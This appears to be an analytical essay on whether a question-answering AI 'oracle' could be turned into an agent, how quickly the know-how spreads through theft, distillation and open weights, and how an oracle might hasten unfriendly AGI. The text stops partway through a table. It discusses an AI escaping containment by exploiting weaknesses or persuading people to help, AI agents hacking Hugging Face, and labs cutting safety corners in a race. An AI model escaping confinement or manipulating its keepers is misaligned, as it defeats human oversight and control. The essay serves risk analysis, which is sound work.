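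There are good reasons to doubt that people who want an AI to act will want a general agent. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates his view with a superintelligent version of Google Translate, which would handle puns in hundreds of languages but have no goals beyond translation. Such services might become widespread before any superintelligent agent arrived. Similarly, a trading firm wants a program that buys shares quickly and that its staff can switch off, not one that also pursues its own plans. An army has even more reason to avoid a weapon that might turn on it.

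This objection is a reason to expect fewer people to knowingly release a general agent, but it is weaker against gradual change. Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A company could give its oracle access to email in March, to the purchasing account in June and to the hiring system the next year, without ever deciding to build an autonomous AGI.

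### Conversion without a decision to release

An oracle can also start to affect the world directly without its owner intending it, if it escapes containment by exploiting a technical weakness or persuading somebody to help. Sotala observes that researchers have been reluctant to claim they could confine a mind much smarter than their own against its will, though he thinks careful designers might combine external safeguards with an AI that is inclined to stay confined.

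How likely an oracle is to become an agent by escaping depends on whether it has goals. An oracle with goals is already an agent in most respects, and only confinement limits it to answering questions. If it escaped, it would need no further conversion, although it might lack practice at acting. An oracle without goals has no reason to escape, so failed containment more often means that somebody steals a copy and then has to turn it into an agent.

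A user can turn an oracle into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program that carries out its answers. The user gives the program a goal, and the program queries the oracle for the first step. The program carries out that step, for example by running a search or sending a message, then reports the result to the oracle and requests the next step. The loop continues until the oracle replies that the goal is complete. This requires no escape and no change to the oracle, which still only answers questions.

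This route is the hardest for an owner to close, because anyone who can question the oracle and run a program can use it. The owner would have to restrict who may ask questions, how often, or about what, since guarding the oracle's code doesn't help. Each restriction makes the oracle less useful. An owner could largely close this route by allowing only a few trusted people to ask questions and making them type the questions by hand.

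People, rather than a program, can carry out an oracle's advice. Sotala describes an AI that stays confined but ends up in control anyway, because its keepers lack the time, ability or confidence to question its advice. A bureaucrat who follows every recommendation can't be blamed for the results. Operators of some defensive weapons already have only seconds to accept or override what the computer proposes. In such cases a person still formally approves every action, so an outside observer might find it hard to say when the oracle became an agent. If oracles became agents this way, most of the window could pass without people noticing that it was closing.

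### The language models of 2023

Language models provide a partial test of how easily an oracle can be turned into an agent. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, most people used it as a limited sort of oracle, typing questions and reading the replies. On 30 March, 16 days later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, a program that used GPT-4 to pursue goals with much less supervision, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI had the model before it was public, so the 16 days measure only how long an outsider took.

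Auto-GPT was a loop of the kind described above. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* explains that it splits a user's goal into smaller tasks and automates them in sequence, and that agents of this type use the result of each step to decide on the next. Auto-GPT used GPT-4 unmodified and relied on other parts that already existed. Fortune lists LangChain, a free software tool for linking a series of prompts, and Pinecone, a database that stored earlier replies as a memory.

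Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built a similar program called BabyAGI, which used GPT-4 to complete tasks, add new ones and reorder them. He then cut it to 105 lines of code and published it for others to build on, as Fast Company Middle East reports. Other developers soon added the ability to write code, work on several tasks in parallel and create further agents. Some added moderation functions.

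The speed supports two of the four claims. Adding action took so few resources that individuals could do it, and nobody had to persuade them. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post from April 2023, credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like GPT-4 but argues that Gwern's prediction was winning, since people were turning such systems into agents as fast as they could.

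The programs did not work well, however. VIPS's *AutoGPT (Original 2023)*, a teaching page, calls the original "unreliable, expensive, and loopy". It describes a user who sets a goal, walks away, and comes back to find that GPT-4 has spent hours making lists and searching the web. This judgement was made in hindsight and isn't based on a measured success rate, but these are the faults to expect from a system that has learned to answer and not to act. A user can correct a chatbot's bad answer before asking the next question, but in a loop without a user, the next question builds on the bad answer.

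Making better agents required more than improving the loop. AI companies later trained language models on tasks with many steps, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In programming, for example, the model reads a faulty program, edits it and runs the tests, and it scores well if the tests pass. By trying the same task many times, it learns to notice a failed edit and attempt another, which it could not easily learn from finished programs alone. The developers have to supply the tasks, a safe place to attempt them, a reliable way to score them and a great deal of computing power.

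By 2026 OpenAI's agents could compromise Hugging Face, so turning a model into a competent agent took at most about three years in this case. This is a poor estimate for a real oracle because the 2026 models were also far more capable than GPT-4, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from practice at taking actions and how much from greater general ability.

If Auto-GPT failed mainly because GPT-4 was too weak, a human-level oracle in the same simple loop might work immediately. An oracle that can predict what will go wrong with a water pump can probably deal with the problem when it happens. But if the main reason was that GPT-4 had never practised, even an excellent oracle would need a period of training first. AlphaGo suggests that both ability and practice matter, since it became a strong player through imitation alone and then improved greatly with practice. A good oracle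 could also shorten the training by writing the tasks and checking the scores, so I wouldn't assume that training would take years, even if lack of practice was the main problem.

### Whether one conversion is enough

A conversion closes the window only if it produces an unfriendly AGI that people can't stop. The programs of 2023 were conversions in the ordinary sense, but they did not close it. Converting a human-level oracle would be much more dangerous, but the resulting system could still be obedient, incompetent, or easy to switch off.

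Language models have been more obedient than some older arguments predicted. Alignment research studies how to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In one of its standard stories, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* pointed out that GPT-4 mostly interpreted instructions with decent common sense, and expected that a robot built on a similar model would fill the cauldron and stop if asked. Another commenter thought this was because the model had learned what people mean by such requests from its training on human writing and examples of dialogue.

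The first commenter did not think this made AI safe, and said concerns about deception and the pursuit of power remained. Common sense about instructions also doesn't protect against an owner who gives harmful ones. But such common sense suggests that many conversions would produce agents that are useful but not dangerous, and that the window could last through many conversions.

On the other hand, conversion is easy to repeat. If each conversion independently has a 1% chance of producing an unfriendly AGI that nobody can stop, ten conversions carry a total risk of about 10%, and a hundred about 63%. These odds are invented too, and real attempts would not be independent. After one agent did serious damage, governments might clamp down on the rest, or other developers might copy the method. The total risk depends heavily on how many groups can convert an oracle, which depends on how fast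 the knowledge spreads.

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that it may be unwise to consider only an AI that could dominate the world completely, since a less capable one could still cause a catastrophe. If he is right, an oracle converted into an agent could do so even if it were somewhat incompetent.

### How short the step is

A quick conversion gives an oracle some way to act. A quick competent conversion also makes it an agent that can complete long tasks despite obstacles and opposition. The evidence that people can convert an oracle quickly is strong. They did it to GPT-4 in 16 days without its developer's help, and they would probably do it to a human-level oracle as soon as they had access. But only a quick competent conversion can close the window, unless an incompetent agent does irreversible harm by accident.

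How long it takes to turn an oracle into a competent agent depends largely on how the oracle acquired its abilities. If its builders trained it only to answer questions, someone would have to give it practice at acting, which might take days or years. Karnofsky had this case in mind, and here Dai's "short step" could take long enough for some of Armstrong's experiments.

A laboratory might first train a system to act and later restrict it to answering questions. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system, for instance, could already run code. An oracle built from such agents would have learned to act before the window opened, so its owner could turn it into a competent agent in as little as an afternoon by lifting the restrictions.

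## How fast the knowledge of building oracles would spread

If an owner could turn an oracle into an agent in an afternoon but chooses not to, the window may stay open for years, provided that nobody else has an oracle. How soon others get one depends on whether they obtain the finished system, the method, or only the news that somebody has succeeded. For a present-day model, the finished system is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A thief can copy that file in hours or days. A group that has the method must still do the training, and a group that has only the news must repeat most of the work.

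### How rivals learn to build the same thing

AI researchers used to publish most of their methods. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Companies had a selfish reason to allow this, because the best young researchers prefer employers that let them display their skill by publishing. Bostrom also pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever has it first keeps a short monopoly even if anyone may use it.

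Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He found that developers who kept their large models private still published data, software tools and smaller models, each of which made it easier for others to build a large one. He called this a "diffusion cascade".

Some rivals can build a similar system once they learn that one works. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like it. Cottier thought they hadn't done so because they didn't know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably larger ones improve. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Its example is AlphaFold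 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a program that scored 80% on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

Armstrong hoped that a working oracle would make people take AI seriously, but an announcement that alarmed governments would also show every well-funded laboratory that an oracle is possible.

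Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including what nobody wrote down. Epoch AI notes that people have moved from OpenAI to poorer companies such as Mistral AI, but they also move the other way, especially from universities to rich laboratories. So staff turnover generally spreads knowledge, but it doesn't always help lagging developers catch up.

An oracle's answers are another way to copy it. A rival can ask millions of questions and train its own model to give the same replies, a practice called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples from its own model, R1. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. One of the smaller models scored 62%, and another, about a twentieth the size of that one, scored 34%.

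Rivals can also train on a model's answers without permission, a form of distillation. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The follower would still have to train its model by trial and error to make it reason well in many settings. An oracle's owner could make distillation harder by rationing the answers, but this would also make the oracle less useful.

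Finally, some developers release "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, while "closed" models run only on computers that the developer controls. Running a model is much cheaper than building one. Cottier estimated that a day's use of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, cost $240 in computing, and that even the largest practical use of such a model would cost about a fifth as much as developing it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Releasing an oracle's weights could therefore raise the number of owners from a handful to thousands.

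### What slows the followers

Most followers lack computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for the final training of a model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final training, which suggests that they can't simply copy the results of other companies' experiments. Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own, while the leader moved further ahead.

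This obstacle shrinks over time. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that the computing for Meta's copy two years later cost $1.7 million. Newer chips accounted for part of the saving, and published methods and free software had made the job easier.

The United States tries to slow China's AI progress by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The controls don't account for the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have less money and pay their researchers less. *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that the gap won't narrow much for two or three years, but treats the longer run as less certain because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or wait for domestic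 factories to improve.

Unwritten know-how was the second largest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training very large models, including finding faults that appear only at that size. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when he wrote. This obstacle might be smaller for copying an oracle, because anyone allowed to question the first oracle could ask it for the missing advice.

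An oracle could also widen the gap. Epoch AI expects that the companies with the most computing power will be able to run the most automated researchers, and so improve their own systems faster than their rivals. If the first oracle is good at AI research, its owner's lead might grow as long as the owner keeps rivals from using it.

Keeping the idea secret helps only until another group has it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months, and that DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher, a better model, by nine. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread significantly. But he expected that if nobody had published the work on GPT-3, another group would have come up with an equally capable model or the rules behind it in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

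### Whether a military project could keep the secret

An army that built the first oracle would not publish its method, sell answers or release the weights, and it could try to hide the oracle's existence. But it could not rule out theft, so Dai doubted that it would keep the secret.

The atomic bomb is the usual comparison. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design well before then, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied it. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium.

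Other Cold War lags were shorter. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later because it was already developing suitable rockets. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists several such races, with lags of months to years.

The four-year American monopoly on the bomb is probably a poor guide to how long a lead would last if an oracle were stolen. Whoever obtained an oracle's weights would have the oracle itself, and would need enough computers to run it, which is a much smaller obstacle than the plutonium industry needed to build a bomb from a stolen design. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, notes that criminal groups have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government. These are a closer parallel because, like an oracle, they were finished software that their owners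 had strong reasons to guard.

AI is also making it cheaper to break into computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. By the time an oracle exists, thieves will probably have better tools.

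None of this is evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model. Cottier left espionage and leaks by staff out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to 2022. The lack of known thefts is only weakly reassuring, though, because neither thief nor victim has much reason to announce one. Dai's doubt seems reasonable. A military secret might well last for years, but a theft could suddenly cut the lag to almost nothing.

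### Measured lags between language models

How long it takes to match a language model depends on what counts as matching it. DeepMind had produced Gopher within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but outsiders did not learn of it until much later. Meta completed the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 after 23 months. The window would depend on the shorter time, because a rival's oracle is dangerous whether or not the public knows about it.

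Estimates of the lag behind o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, vary similarly. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched several of o1's test scores. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis posted on LessWrong, counts this as a lag of 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses its own combination of tests and finds that DeepSeek did not close the gap completely until it updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1's preview.

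Several groups have measured how far open models trailed closed ones in 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. *How far behind are open models* measures how long an open model takes to reach each score on 17 tests after a closed model does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

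| What the test covers | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 if the open model must score strictly higher | Epoch AI |
| Tests whose questions are public | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Tests whose questions are private | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
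| Long simulated attacks on a company network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The private tests are probably the best guide for an oracle, since people would want to ask it questions nobody has answered. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on close imitations, which raises its score without making it much more capable. However, the figure for private tests may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in those companies' versions can lower the scores.

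Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched each era's first leading closed model in half the time it took in the era before. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. It uses many more comparisons, and three eras are too few to support a forecast that the lag will keep halving.

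All of these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In August the two institutes tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3, and found that it also trailed by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If so, a copy made from an oracle's answers could look close to the original on ordinary tests but be much weaker at the most dangerous tasks.

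Lags between release dates also leave out the time when only the developer has the model. Dai's window opens when the oracle first works, so it includes this time. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Anthropic more recently waited about 114 days to release a model. If the leader waits 114 days and a follower releases a comparable model four months later, as soon as it is trained, the follower finishes training nearly eight months after the leader.

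The nearest rival is often another closed laboratory, which may need far less time to reproduce an advance than the makers of open models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a secondhand claim that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. This is plausible for a company that already had the staff and computers. An oracle would probably reach a few rich rivals within weeks or months of its announcement, and many more people only when somebody released or leaked a set of weights.

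These lags are between companies that sell access to their models and hire one another's staff. If an oracle's builders kept it secret, the knowledge of how to build one would probably spread more slowly. It could spread faster if the oracle depended on one idea simple enough to explain in a sentence.

### One owner, ten owners, and a number that doubles

The window closes at the first disaster, whoever causes it, so every new owner shortens the expected wait. Suppose that each group with an oracle produces an unfriendly AGI at a steady rate of *h* = 5% a year. The figure is only illustrative. With *n* such groups acting independently, the chance that the window is still open after *t* years is

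P(open) = e^(−*n* × *h* × *t*)

The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

*t* = ln 2 / (*n* × *h*) = 0.693 / (*n* × 0.05)

With one group this gives 13.9 years, and with ten groups 1.4 years. (A flat 5% chance in each calendar year, instead of a continuous rate, would give 13.5 years for one group.)

If there is one group at first and the number doubles every year, there are 2^*t* groups after *t* years. The risk that has built up by then is *h* × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2, and the median comes when this equals ln 2:

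2^*t* = 1 + (ln 2)² / *h* = 1 + 0.480 / 0.05 = 10.6

so *t* is about 3.4 years. By that time the first group alone would have had only a 16% chance of causing a disaster.

| Number of groups | Yearly rate for each | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 13.9 years |
| Ten | 5% | 1.4 years |
| One at first, doubling every year | 5% | 3.4 years |
| One at first, doubling every two years | 5% | 5.1 years |
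| One at first, doubling every year | 0.5% | 6.6 years |
| One for four months, then ten | 5% | 1.7 years |
| One for four years, then ten | 5% | 5.0 years |

As long as the number of groups keeps doubling, making every group ten times safer less than doubles the wait. The last two rows compare a lag like that of the open models in early 2026 with a lag like that of the Soviet bomb. The longer lag adds 3.3 years to the median wait, and only one group has an oracle for nearly all of that added time.

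The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the groups would have a lot in common. Suppose there is a 50% chance that oracles are harmless in everyone's hands and a 50% chance that they carry a 10% yearly risk for each group. The average risk is still 5%. With ten groups, the chance that the window is open after five years is 8% if the risks are independent, but 50% if they are shared in this way. Copying makes shared outcomes more likely, since groups that run the same stolen weights or train on the same answers will tend to have oracles with the same faults. One group's behaviour can also change another's, as when competition makes both hurry.

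The risk would not stay constant either. A group might make most of its mistakes in the first month and learn from them, or it might grow careless after years without an accident while its oracle became more capable. The risk would also differ between groups. If nine groups ran a risk of 1% a year and the tenth ran a risk of 41%, the average would be 5% and the median wait would still be 1.4 years. Stopping the tenth group would raise the median wait to 7.7 years. Whether the knowledge reaches the most reckless group may therefore matter more than how many groups have it.

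### Openness or secrecy

The calculation favours secrecy but leaves out the danger from the first owner's power. A group that kept an oracle to itself could gain an enormous advantage, and no outsider could check what the group was asking it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. She also noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be.

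Bostrom considered openness mostly beneficial in the short term, since it lets more people use existing methods at little cost. He was less sure that it speeds up research over a longer period. Open researchers duplicate less of each other's work, but companies may invest less if competitors can immediately use their results. When advanced AI is close, he thought, sharing code, scientific results and possibly knowledge of capabilities could bring competitors so close together that none could use a safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance without falling behind. He also thought that whether openness is desirable might depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to give equal weight to future generations.

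The argument about open weights in 2026 is partly about defence. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that this is overstated, because a gang of extortionists can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best where defenders can act as quickly as attackers. It is weaker for an oracle, because one owner's defences don't stop another owner from turning an oracle into an agent.

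AISI also notes that open weights let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work, and that some safety research requires direct access to the weights. But a developer that has released its weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can often remove the safeguards that remain. Because a release can't be undone, an owner has a good reason to begin with secrecy, which leaves the option of releasing the weights later.

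Bostrom preferred partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. For an oracle, this could mean publishing how the builders confine it and what they intend to do with it, while keeping the weights and training method secret. This would partly answer the objection to concentrated power and let other groups copy the precautions. But it would also reveal that the oracle exists, and Rethink Priorities' study found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the most important factor in speeding up the building of similar models.

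## How an oracle could bring unfriendly AGI nearer

An oracle could hasten unfriendly AGI even if its owner never lets it act and nobody copies it. Somebody might ask it how to build an agent, or researchers might use it to speed up their ordinary work on AI. News of its success could attract money and competitors, and a few years of safe operation could persuade people that agents would be safe too. Any of these could shorten the window, but they hasten unfriendly AGI only if the window is shorter than the oracle's head start.

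### Asking for the design of an agent

In December 2005, Michael Wilson objected on the SL4 mailing list to the idea, which he attributed to Bostrom, that an oracle should be available to the public or at least to experts. Wilson thought misuse would be unavoidable even in the short time before "some fool asks one how to build a seed AI", an AI that can improve its own design. He did expect an oracle to reduce risk if cautious researchers built it and used it in secret.

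Once the oracle has replied, the fool in this example needs neither the oracle nor its code, because anybody who obtains the text of the design can use it. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, answered Wilson with the example of an oracle limited to five seconds of computing and a ten-page printout. Those limits might stop it from seizing resources to improve its answer, but ten pages can hold a lot. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is about that long.

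Bostrom agreed that the right to ask questions would have to be limited, but he argued that somebody unwise enough to ask a dangerous question would presumably build an unsafe AI directly if there were no oracle. The argument is good for the group that controls the first AGI, which is the group he had in mind. If that group could have built an unsafe agent by itself in six months, the oracle's advice can save it six months at most. The argument fails for people who can question the oracle but could never have designed an agent themselves. They would still need the computing power to build one, so the danger comes mainly from organisations that have plenty of computers but lack the ideas to design an agent.

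An innocent question could have the same result. In one forum example, a paperclip manufacturer asks how to make paperclips and gets a design for a machine that would turn everything it can reach into paperclips. He then asks for a method he would be willing to use, and the oracle gives him a similar design that looks harmless. The example depends on the oracle searching for whatever produces the most paperclips. An oracle that predicted a competent engineer's answer would probably recommend a better wire-bending machine.

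Yudkowsky asked in *Dreams of Friendliness* whether an oracle would weigh the consequences of its answers or warn the person asking. Warnings would protect the manufacturer, but an oracle that chose its answers by their consequences would have preferences about the world, which makes it more like an agent.

The danger would matter less if an oracle gave just as much help to people building a friendly AI. In a LessWrong debate in the early 2010s, somebody suggested asking an oracle how to build one, and another user replied that neither the oracle nor the person asking would understand the question. One user proposed a "halting oracle", an impossible device that reports whether any given program will eventually stop, as an upper limit on what an oracle could do. It could settle many mathematical conjectures, because a mathematician can write a program that searches for a counterexample and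 stops if it finds one. It would do little for the problem Dai raised, of working out what a friendly AI should value. But it would help with building a capable AI, because it would make it possible to compute Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no ordinary computer can carry out exactly.

Others thought a safe oracle could still be a step toward friendly AI. One suggested that its owners could use it to solve a problem such as protein folding, then hire the best researchers with the prestige and money they gained. Armstrong argued that an oracle that made predictions would suit people well because they are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. Another commenter doubted that an oracle would be so useful for building AGI, since an oracle working alone would probably design a less intelligent agent than people could build with a broader set of tools.

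The claim that nobody could ask the question properly looks weaker now that language models interpret most requests sensibly. An oracle could presumably turn a vague question about values into a precise proposal, but checking the proposal would be harder. Someone who wants a more capable AI can run the oracle's design and see whether it performs better, but running a design to find out whether its goals are good could be fatal if they aren't. So an oracle would probably still be more useful to people who only want capability.

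### Speeding up AI research

An oracle doesn't have to supply a complete design. If it has a head start of *H* years and makes all the remaining research *k* times as fast, the window is *H*/*k* and the shift is

S = *H*/*k* − *H*

With *H* = 6 and *k* = 1.5, unfriendly AGI arrives after four years instead of six. A 10% increase in speed brings it forward by more than six months.

The speed could also keep rising, because better AI helps researchers build still better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or researchers may run short of something else, such as computing power for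 experiments. By their calculation, progress keeps accelerating without any more people or computers only if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many tests. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The calculation takes both to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The gain in capability from better algorithms is about 6.5, which means tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score. The remaining term must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

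Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

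An oracle could hasten unfriendly AGI without meeting this condition, because the calculation with *k* requires only that research goes faster than before, not that it keeps getting faster.

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But in September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's technical document, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of research attributable to AI.

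These findings are compatible if writing code was only a small part of what held researchers back. By Amdahl's law, if programming took a hypothetical third of a project's time and AI eliminated it, the project would go only 1.5 times as fast. Experiments take up much of the remaining time, and by one Epoch AI estimate they used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps in training a model each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Further progress on that step cannot bring the saving above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI improves the other step too. They expect the fastest progress in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. That could make algorithms much more efficient without bringing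 AGI much nearer.

Most of this evidence concerns agents. The systems that write Anthropic's code also edit files and run tests, which an oracle would leave to people. Two other findings concern work closer to what an oracle would do. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2025 that AI's research ideas were rated higher than people's.

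Neither result measures how much time such advice would save, but the advice could be more valuable than fast coding. If an oracle's advice let researchers reach the same result with half the experiments, it would halve the time spent on experiments, which is the part of research that coding agents do least to shorten.

However, companies in a world without an oracle would still use agents and chatbots to speed up research, so only the extra speed from the oracle counts towards the shift. If agents already did most AI research when the oracle arrived, *k* might be close to 1. It would be much higher if the oracle were a large advance on other available AI. An oracle could also speed up alignment research, but that would not by itself delay unfriendly AGI.

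### Money and competitors

An oracle's owner could sell its answers and spend the income on more computers, which would help the owner build a more capable system. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model. They also note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Investors decide based on what they expect a company to earn later, so a convincing demonstration could bring in money before the oracle had earned any.

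OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had this kind of effect. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 Microsoft, which had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, announced a further investment that news reports put at $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion.

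ChatGPT did not cause all of this. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than three months before it released ChatGPT. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, so its willingness to release one changed first. Image generators had also excited investors earlier in 2022. The Stanford report found that private investment in AI as a whole fell in 2023, so some of the money probably moved from other kinds of AI.

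Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable models had also been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth began long before ChatGPT, but it might have slowed without new investors, because each generation of models cost more than the last. ChatGPT's clearest effects were to hurry companies into releasing products and to help fund growth already under way. It may have brought AGI nearer, but these figures can't show by how much.

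An oracle might cause a smaller surge because AI companies already spend so much. Companies also need time to turn money into computing power. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local opposition.

Competitors could do more harm by rushing their AI work than by spending more on it. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a strong first-mover advantage rewards groups that cut corners on safety. A group that takes a year to test how well it can contain its AI may lose to one that doesn't.

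*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

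The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

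*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows its own capability and the case in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
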